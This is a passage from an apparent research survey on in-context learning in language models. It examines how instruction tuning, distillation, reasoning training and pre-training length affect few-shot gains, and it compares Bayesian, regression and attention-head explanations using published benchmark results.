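Untuned GPT-2 has the same context window as LaMini, so testing both with zero and five examples would show whether the tuning caused the loss of accuracy. If only LaMini lost accuracy, the tuning would be responsible. If GPT-2 lost as much, the cause would more likely be the window or GPT-2 itself. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report this comparison.

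Distillation alone cannot be the cause, because Gemma 2, one of the two distilled families the survey names, gained more from examples than any other model. The other family, LaMini-GPT, learned to imitate finished answers after its pre-training, while Google trained the small Gemma 2 models during pre-training to match a larger model's next-token probabilities. LaMini-GPT's inclusion is also odd, because Lu and colleagues meant to leave out models fine-tuned from other models.

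### Weakening instruction tuning step by step

If instruction tuning makes a model worse at using examples, undoing part of the tuning should help. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tested this without any new training. They took the weights of a base model and of its instruction-tuned version and mixed them:

mixed weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)

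At λ = 0 the result is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the fully tuned model. For example, if a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the tuned model, it becomes 0.25 at λ = 5/8. The researchers tried nine values of λ on 18 models with at least 1 billion parameters, and measured average performance on 21 data sets with 1 to 20 examples in the prompt. The table shows seven of the models.

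| Model | Base | Fully tuned | Best mixture | λ of best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 5/8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 5/8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9 | 50.5 | 52.8 | 5/8 |
| Mistral 7B, first version | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 |

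All 18 models did best with less than full tuning, and 17 of them beat both their base and fully tuned versions. The improvements are small, at most 2.5 points over the better of the two, and picking the best of nine mixtures on the same benchmark exaggerates them somewhat. At the best λ, the two smallest models also had a win rate 8.9 points lower on a test of open-ended instructions.

Full tuning lowered the few-shot score in nine models and raised it in the other nine. The two smallest models each improved by about 2 points. So instruction tuning does not generally make small models worse at few-shot tasks, and LaMini's loss probably comes from something specific to how its developers tuned it.

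The best λ also differed between benchmarks. In both Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, HellaSwag scores peaked at λ = 2/8 and ARC-Challenge scores at 5/8. PIQA scores peaked at 2/8 in the 1B model and 3/8 in the 3B model, and MMLU scores at 7/8 and 6/8. LaMini's tuning similarly raised ARC-Challenge scores and lowered HellaSwag scores. Both results fit the idea that HellaSwag resembles ordinary pre-training text, since tuning seems to help much more with answering exam questions than with continuing a story.

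İrsoy and colleagues did not test the models without examples, so their scores do not show how much examples changed accuracy. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematics both with and without examples. They compared base and tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right.

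Without examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the tuned version scored 32.7 points lower. With eight worked examples, the base model reached 95.4% and the tuned model 91.5%. The examples therefore raised accuracy by about 33 points for the tuned model and by fewer than 5 for the base model. In LaMini's case, by contrast, a tuned model lost accuracy.

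Part of the 33 points may come from how the researchers produced the 20 attempts. For base models, they made the model start with different first words and then take its most probable continuation. For tuned models, they drew answers at random from the model's probabilities. A method that gives more varied attempts is more likely to succeed at least once in 20, whatever the prompt.

Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models also improve with examples, but in their own table four of the eight base models scored lower on GSM8K with examples. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, accuracy also fell for two small models, from 61.9% to 44.8% for SmolLM 3B and from 62.1% to 46.4% for Llama 3B. However, these two models have identical zero-shot scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories. One row may be a copy of the other, so the two falls count as one uncertain case at most.

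### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models are trained to write out their working at length before they answer. Several small ones were trained by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In these small models, in-context examples often lower accuracy.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the answer options. Accuracy fell steadily as they added examples. It fell with examples that gave only the question and final answer, with short human-written solutions and with long reasoning written by a model. The bare answers did the most harm. The researchers then compared prompts in three other models:

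| Model | No examples | Short human-written solutions | Long model-written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 44.5 | 41.2 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | 51.8 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.2 | 53.7 | 50.1 |

GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat less because both prompts use the same questions. Only the 11.8-point loss of the 8-billion-parameter model is clear by itself. The other five losses are better evidence together than any one of them is alone.

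Xiong and colleagues also had another language model divide each piece of working into steps and mark which steps supported or contradicted one another. With short solutions in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model's working shrank from 11.6 steps to 8.6 on average, and the share of steps that led to more than one later step fell from 56% to 25%. The models seem to copy the linear reasoning of the examples and explore fewer alternatives. *DeepSEA* offered a similar explanation for losses in accuracy in mathematics. These measurements support that explanation but do not prove it, because the difficulty of a question may also affect how a model writes.

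Better examples did not prevent the loss of accuracy in *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). For each test question, the researchers searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt with R1's full reasoning. They tested three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and two R1-distilled models of 7 and 32 billion. All five lost accuracy on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, and the losses grew with more examples. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the smaller losses there could be chance.

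The R1-distilled models were trained on this same style of reasoning, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain their drop in accuracy. An unfamiliar arrangement, with several problems in one prompt, could still explain it if the models were trained on one problem at a time.

Wang and colleagues read the models' answers and found two kinds of mistake. Sometimes a model treated the test question as if it were the example. An example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers led one model to reuse the step "sum to around 18" in a question about divisibility by 22, where it was wrong. In other cases the model failed to reuse a helpful method. One example listed the forbidden pairs of neighbours, and the test question needed the same kind of list for groups of three adjacent chairs. The model skipped the list and forbade all pairs.

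The researchers then had the models compare the example with the test question, extract a general lesson and solve the question without seeing the example's working. With a further round of self-correction, the distilled 7-billion model scored 12.0 points higher on AIME than it did without examples, and Qwen3 1.7B scored 6.7 points higher. Good examples may therefore contain information these models can use. But the procedure also gives a model several extra passes over the question, which might have helped even without an example.

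### Recognition and learning during pre-training

Instruction tuning and distillation often come after pre-training, the phase in which a base model learns to predict text. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during this phase. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) used such checkpoints to track how task recognition and task learning develop. They measured recognition as accuracy with random labels and learning as accuracy with arbitrary symbols as labels, on 16 classification data sets with 16 examples per prompt.

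The two abilities often moved in opposite directions. The researchers counted competition whenever one accuracy rose and the other fell between checkpoints, each by more than a point. They defined its intensity as the fall divided by the rise, so a fall of 2 points and a rise of 4 give an intensity of 0.5. Every model they examined showed competition, and in some models it occurred between more than half of the checkpoints.

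Models with more intense competition tended to have lower few-shot accuracy at the end of training (r = −0.59). The study covered at most 11 models, too few for a correlation of this size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. MiniCPM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, did not fit the trend.

The comparison within the Pythia family is more useful here because its models differ only in size. The average intensity fell sharply as the models grew, except for the 1-billion-parameter model. Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room for both abilities, while a small one must use the same neurons for each. This would help explain why small models show so little task learning, but the researchers did not look inside the networks to check.

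They showed that recognition and learning can peak at different points in training. When they combined the checkpoint that was best at recognition with the one that was best at learning, the two small models together outperformed a single model with more than twice their combined parameters. Apparently, a small model can be weaker in some ability at the end of training than it was earlier.

### In-context learning that fades

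Small experimental networks can completely lose the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes networks that were given labelled items followed by an item to label. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either use the label in the prompt or memorise it. The networks first learned to use the prompt. With much longer training, they slowly switched to memorised labels, while their error on the training data kept falling. Earlier studies stopped training before in-context learning peaked, so they could not have detected the decline.

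Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied how a two-layer network's strategy changed during training. The network labelled images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a third to label, from one of the same two classes. The researchers tested the network by swapping the two labels in the prompt. A network that uses the labels in the prompt would give the swapped label, while one that relies on memory would give the original label. As training went on, the network's answers moved from the swapped label to the original one.

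A mixed strategy replaced in-context learning. The network memorized which label belonged to each character, but it could produce the label only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, next to any image. When the label was missing, the network did barely better than guessing. Language models behave similarly when their accuracy depends on having the set of possible answers in the prompt but hardly on which answer is paired with which example. The two strategies shared the network's second layer, and Singh and colleagues argue that this is why in-context learning appeared at all before it was replaced. In-context learning did not fade when the image to label was identical to one of the images in the prompt.

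*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) offers a general explanation in which a strategy that fits the training data slightly better but takes longer to learn gradually displaces one that works better on new data. This is textbook overfitting, and it gives a possible mechanism for the survey's guess about LaMini. However, it depends on the training data repeating. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) notes that a network trained on 200,000 batches of 2,048 prompts, each with its own random classes, sees about 410 million different sets of classes, which it cannot memorise, so it has to keep using the prompt.

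*Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that models trained on real language can lose some of their ability to learn from context as training continues. It tested BERT-style models, an older kind that fills in missing words, at different points in training on recognising a word's part of speech. A model can either remember a word's part of speech or work it out from the sentence. One form of the ability to work it out fell to chance level after fairly few training steps, and another faded over a much longer period.

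### Small models and very long training

If the same thing happened in today's language models, small ones would be most at risk. A common scaling rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Lu and colleagues found that developers often train small models far beyond this, because phones can run only small models, and more training is the remaining way to improve them. The 500-million-parameter Qwen2 model was trained on 12 trillion tokens, or 24,000 per parameter, 1,200 times the recommended amount.

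There is no sign in the benchmark scores that longer training removes the few-shot gain. The next table compares four models of about 3 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 53 billion | 20 | +2.1 |
| OPT 2.7B | 180 billion | 67 | +3.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 300 billion | 107 | +4.0 |
| OpenELM 3B | 1.5 trillion | 500 | +6.7 |

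The gain rises with the amount of training text, whereas it would fall if fading occurred. The comparison is rough because the OpenELM test used 25 examples and length normalisation, the others used five examples and raw totals, and the models were trained on different texts. Similarly, few-shot accuracy with correct labels was highest at the end of training in the checkpoints that Wang, Tang and colleagues studied. But none of these models was trained on close to 24,000 tokens per parameter, so fading at that extreme remains possible.

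*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extending pre-training can make a model worse after instruction tuning. With longer pre-training, a model forgets more when tuning changes its weights by the same amount, and at some point the extra forgetting outweighs what the additional pre-training taught it. A small model pre-trained for that long could then score lower after instruction tuning than one with less pre-training, both with and without examples, so its few-shot gain could be larger or smaller.

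## Theories of why gain depends on model size and task

Differences in training explain some of the variation in few-shot gain, but not why one model gains several points on ARC and nothing on HellaSwag, or why the ARC gain tends to grow with size in families that share a training recipe. Several theories describe what a model does with its examples. Most come from artificial settings simple enough to analyze exactly, so they need checking against the measured results.

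### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat examples as evidence about which task the prompt contains. To predict the next word of a document, it helps to know what kind of document it is. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt might contain "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and end with "Marie Curie was". A model that has identified the pattern will then put most of its probability on "Polish". In symbols:

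P(y | x, D) = Σ P(t | D) × P(y | x, t)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and D is the set of examples. The sum runs over every task t that the model learned in training. P(t | D) is the weight the model gives to task t given the examples. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to P(t) × P(D | t), where P(t) is the task's weight before the examples and P(D | t) is the probability of the examples under that task.

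Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the right task. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.6 on the right task and 0.4 on one rival, which gives odds of 1.5. If each example is 1.43 times as probable under the right task as under the rival, five examples raise the odds to 9 (a weight of 0.9), and ten raise them to about 54 (a weight of 0.98). Most of the change in weight comes early, which matches the average curves that level off within about eight examples.

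Xie and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches the best possible level as examples accumulate, as long as each example adds more evidence about the task than the jump between examples takes away. These jumps are improbable even under the right task. In a biography, for example, an occupation normally follows "German", not a new name like "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples carry more evidence, so they meet the condition more easily. The questions count as evidence along with the answers, which fits the finding that wrong answers reduced accuracy only slightly in the label experiments.

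The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, so it makes no prediction about model size. It also assumes that the task was part of training. In-context learning failed when the researchers trained small transformers on artificial text with five hidden patterns and then tested them on new patterns.

The same experiments give only weak evidence that size alone helps. With a 50-token vocabulary, a 12-layer and a 16-layer model predicted text equally well, and the larger one was more accurate with 64 examples (84.7% vs. 81.2%). But the 95% intervals overlap, and with a 150-token vocabulary the 12-layer model did slightly better. A 4-layer model scored 60.2%, but it also predicted text less well. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 95.8% with a quarter of the largest transformer's parameters.

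### A formula for the gain

A simplified version of the Bayesian account shows how gain could depend on size and task. It is an illustration and does not come from Xie and colleagues. Let p be the weight on the right task, a the model's accuracy when it treats the question as that task, and b its accuracy otherwise. Accuracy is then p × a + (1 − p) × b. Subtracting the zero-shot accuracy from the k-shot accuracy leaves

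gain = (p_k − p_0) × (a − b)

The gain is large only if the examples give the model new information about the task and the model has learned enough to benefit from it. The next table shows three invented cases in which the examples multiply the odds of the right task by six.

| Case | a | b | p, without → with examples | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, exam question | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 63.0 → 72.0 | +9.0 |
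| Small model, exam question | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 41.0 → 44.0 | +3.0 |
| Large model, plain continuation | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.98 → 0.997 | 74.4 → 74.9 | +0.5 |

The exam examples improve both models' recognition of the task equally, but they raise the large model's accuracy three times as much because it can answer more of the questions once it recognises the task. The large model already recognises the plain continuation task almost completely without examples, so even infinitely many could add only 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percentage points.

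The first two cases reproduce the ARC-Challenge gain that grows with model size in the Pythia and OpenELM families. The third reproduces the flat HellaSwag scores at any level of accuracy. The formula also conflicts with the idea that easy questions leave less to gain, because harder questions lower a, which narrows the gap between a and b and shrinks the gain. GPT-3's results on the two ARC sets suggest this pattern.

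Fitting these patterns is a weak test of the formula, because it has four unknowns and a benchmark table gives only two accuracies per model. The formula is also only approximate, because a model picks the option with the highest combined probability, so its accuracy need not change in proportion to p.

The formula has no term for learning a new link between questions and answers. Pan and colleagues found such learning in large models, so examples must do more than raise p in those models. Their random-label results also fit the formula poorly. Random labels still identify the task, so larger models should score higher with them because their a is higher, but accuracy stayed roughly flat as size increased. Larger models may also have learned from the wrong pairings, which would cancel the benefit of a higher a, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

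The formula also leaves out any harm from extra text. If a is greater than b, the gain is negative only when examples lower p, yet five examples lowered LAMBADA accuracy at every size of deduplicated Pythia. Xie and colleagues saw similar losses in their artificial data when the text followed highly predictable patterns, with accuracy falling after the first examples and recovering with more. They suspect that the unnatural jumps between examples disrupt the model's predictions at first, and they list HellaSwag, PIQA and LAMBADA as benchmarks where GPT-3 showed something similar. GPT-3's HellaSwag scores did fall and then recover.

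### Testing the Bayesian curve on real models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the Bayesian account into a curve that they could fit to data. It has the same form as the accuracy formula above, with probabilities in place of accuracies:

P(right answer after n examples) = p_n × P⁺ + (1 − p_n) × P⁻

p_n / (1 − p_n) = (ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^(K × n)

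P⁺ is the probability of the right answer under the right task, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives. ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the starting weights. K measures how much each example counts as evidence.

Arora and colleagues fitted this curve and three non-Bayesian ones to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average error, relative to the average probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.160 to 0.168 for the others. They conclude that real models are compatible with the Bayesian account but that the fit does not prove it. The Bayesian curve extrapolated better on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best.

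The fit leaves out the last 10% of each model's context window because many models got worse there. When P⁺ is greater than P⁻, p_n can only rise, so the formula cannot reproduce that decline or explain over-prompting.

In the artificial data, K tended to increase with the length of the examples, especially in larger models. Larger models may therefore also gain more because each example counts for more, an effect the three invented cases left out. Models with one or two layers showed no in-context learning on this data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also applies a Bayesian model to large language models and uses it to cover activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by editing its activations.

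A more direct test measures whether a model has recognised the task. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unveiling In-Context Learning* with eight models of 1.6 to 40 billion parameters. They converted the hidden state at an example's answer into a ranking of words and looked for the name of the task. With pairs such as "France" and "Paris", "capital" ranked first at layer 17. When they replaced the cities with "foo" and "bar", it ranked far from the top.

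On tasks that the models recognised, one example raised accuracy far above that of an instruction alone and further examples added little, as the Bayesian account predicts. Part of the jump may have come from the example showing the answer format, because an answer counted as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. The models sometimes failed to recognise a task even from correct examples. When this happened and no example resembled the test question, they tended to repeat the first example's label.

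### Larger models use more features

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why wrong labels often affect larger models more. They propose that a small model can use only the strongest features of its input, while a larger one also uses weaker features, some of which are irrelevant. In a film review, for example, the word "positive" is a strong feature, and "even" and "just" are weak ones.

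They proved this for two simplified settings. In the first, each input is a list of numbers and each answer is a weighted sum of them, with new weights in every prompt. The model is a single, simplified attention layer. Its "size" is its rank r, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. The best layer of rank r keeps the r directions in which inputs vary most and ignores the rest. With M examples in the prompt, its squared error is approximately

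error ≈ U + [(r + 1) × S + r × U + r × σ²] / M

S is the strength of the useful signal in the directions the model keeps, U is its strength in the directions the model ignores, and σ² is the variance of random errors in the labels. A larger r moves signal from U to S but also lets in more noise.

The table applies the formula to 16 examples and a total signal strength of 1. It compares a small model (r = 2) with a large one (r = 6).

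| Where the useful signal lies | Labels | Error, small model | Error, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small model's two directions | correct | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| All in the small model's two directions | noisy (σ² = 1) | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Half in the four extra directions | correct | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Half in the four extra directions | noisy (σ² = 1) | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The large model does better than the small one only when its extra directions matter for the task and the labels are correct. In the first row, it does worse even with correct labels because 16 random inputs give a noisy estimate of each direction it uses.

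In the second setting, the label depends on whether two features match, and model size is the number of attention heads. The result is similar. If only two of eight features matter, the small model takes in half as much noise as the large one. In both settings, the gap appears only if the large model has learned useless features in training and the prompt contains noise.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on two-label tasks with 16 examples. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the researchers flipped more of the labels. These results agree with the earlier flipped-label tests but are a poor test of the theory. Random label errors push a model towards guessing, whereas flipping every label teaches it a consistent opposite rule. In the weighted-sum setting, reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction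 at any rank, so the theory does not explain why small language models keep giving the true label. They probably rely on what "positive" and "negative" meant in training, which the theoretical model does not include.

The prediction that noise hurts larger models more has mixed support. Larger models were more prone to copying random words, but unrelated documents generally hurt the smaller Qwen3 models more. Zhao, Fu and colleagues put the test question itself among the examples, with a wrong label. On tasks the models recognised, the smaller ones tended to copy the wrong label, while the larger ones tended to rely on what they had learned in training. The theory also doesn't explain why a small model such as LaMini loses accuracy from correct examples that help larger models.

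### In-context learning as regression

The Bayesian account, in its simple form, has the model choose from a list of known tasks. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied a case where the model must work out a new rule each time. They trained transformers on prompts of up to 40 pairs (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x and the weights changed from prompt to prompt. The standard statistical answer is ridge regression:

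w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the example inputs, y is their answers, w is the estimated weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty on large weights. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

A 16-layer transformer made almost the same predictions as least squares when the answers were exact. When the researchers added noise to the answers, at every noise level its predictions came closest to ridge regression with the best possible λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ridge regression gives the Bayesian average over all possible weights when both weights and noise follow a normal distribution. In this setting, the regression account is therefore a special case of the Bayesian one, with infinitely many possible tasks.

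The models' procedure changed with depth. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. A small model may therefore learn less from the same examples because it can do only a cruder calculation.

Under the regression account, error should fall gradually as examples are added, over a range that depends on the number of unknown weights, d. With exact answers and fewer than d examples, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. If the inputs have no preferred direction, least squares leaves a fraction 1 − k/d of the original squared error after k examples. With eight weights, that is 75% after two examples, 50% after four and none after eight. With noisy answers, *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer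 can reduce the avoidable error to the order of dσ²/k, where σ² is the noise variance, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it.

Such curves fit tasks with an unfamiliar rule, such as altered arithmetic or classifying strings by length. They do not fit the capital-city task, where a single example produced almost all of the gain. The regression theory also cannot explain why wrong answers in the examples reduce accuracy so little on multiple-choice questions, because a regression fitted to wrong answers would make wrong predictions.

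It is also uncertain whether depth explains the differences between language models. The 410-million-parameter Pythia has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter version has 16, both more than the eight that were enough for the regression problems. However, language models need some of their layers to read the text and are not trained on regression, so eight layers may not be enough for them.

### Attention heads that copy and heads that carry the task

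Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that use the examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next. These heads form early in training, at the same time as the model suddenly gets better at using context.

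Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Once induction heads had formed, loss fell by about the same amount between those two points in every model, from those with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, perhaps because they had learned more about the world in training and depended less on the text.

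This resembles the flat HellaSwag scores, but not the growing ARC-Challenge gains in the Pythia and OpenELM families. One reason may be that lower loss on ordinary text and higher accuracy from solved examples measure different things.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this by disabling attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which collect a compact representation of the task from the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the most influential function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, and that some of them are not induction heads.

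To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, inserted the recorded output, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They disabled heads by replacing each one's output with an average over many tasks. Every prompt contained ten examples.

Disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, except in the smallest model, where the effects were about equal. The difference grew with model size. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads lowered accuracy little more than disabling random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for loss reduction, though this difference shrank as models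 grew. Few-shot accuracy and loss reduction therefore depend on partly different attention heads.

The growing role of function-vector heads fits the Bayesian account, since a model would need a compact representation of the task to apply knowledge it already has. The role of copying in the smallest models fits the strong copying in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) further separates the heads in models of 3 to 34 billion parameters into heads for recognising a task and heads for learning one.

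Training also matters. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Many of them began as induction heads, but none turned into induction heads later. This fits the larger ARC-Challenge gains of models with more training tokens per parameter, and gives no sign that the ability to learn from in-context examples fades in ordinary pre-training.

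The function-vector heads did not grow steadily stronger with model size. They were strongest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and very weak in both Pythia 70M and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 70M may be too small to form such heads, and that the width of each head may matter in the others. Disabling heads shows which ones a model relies on, but it does not predict how many points of accuracy the model will gain from examples.
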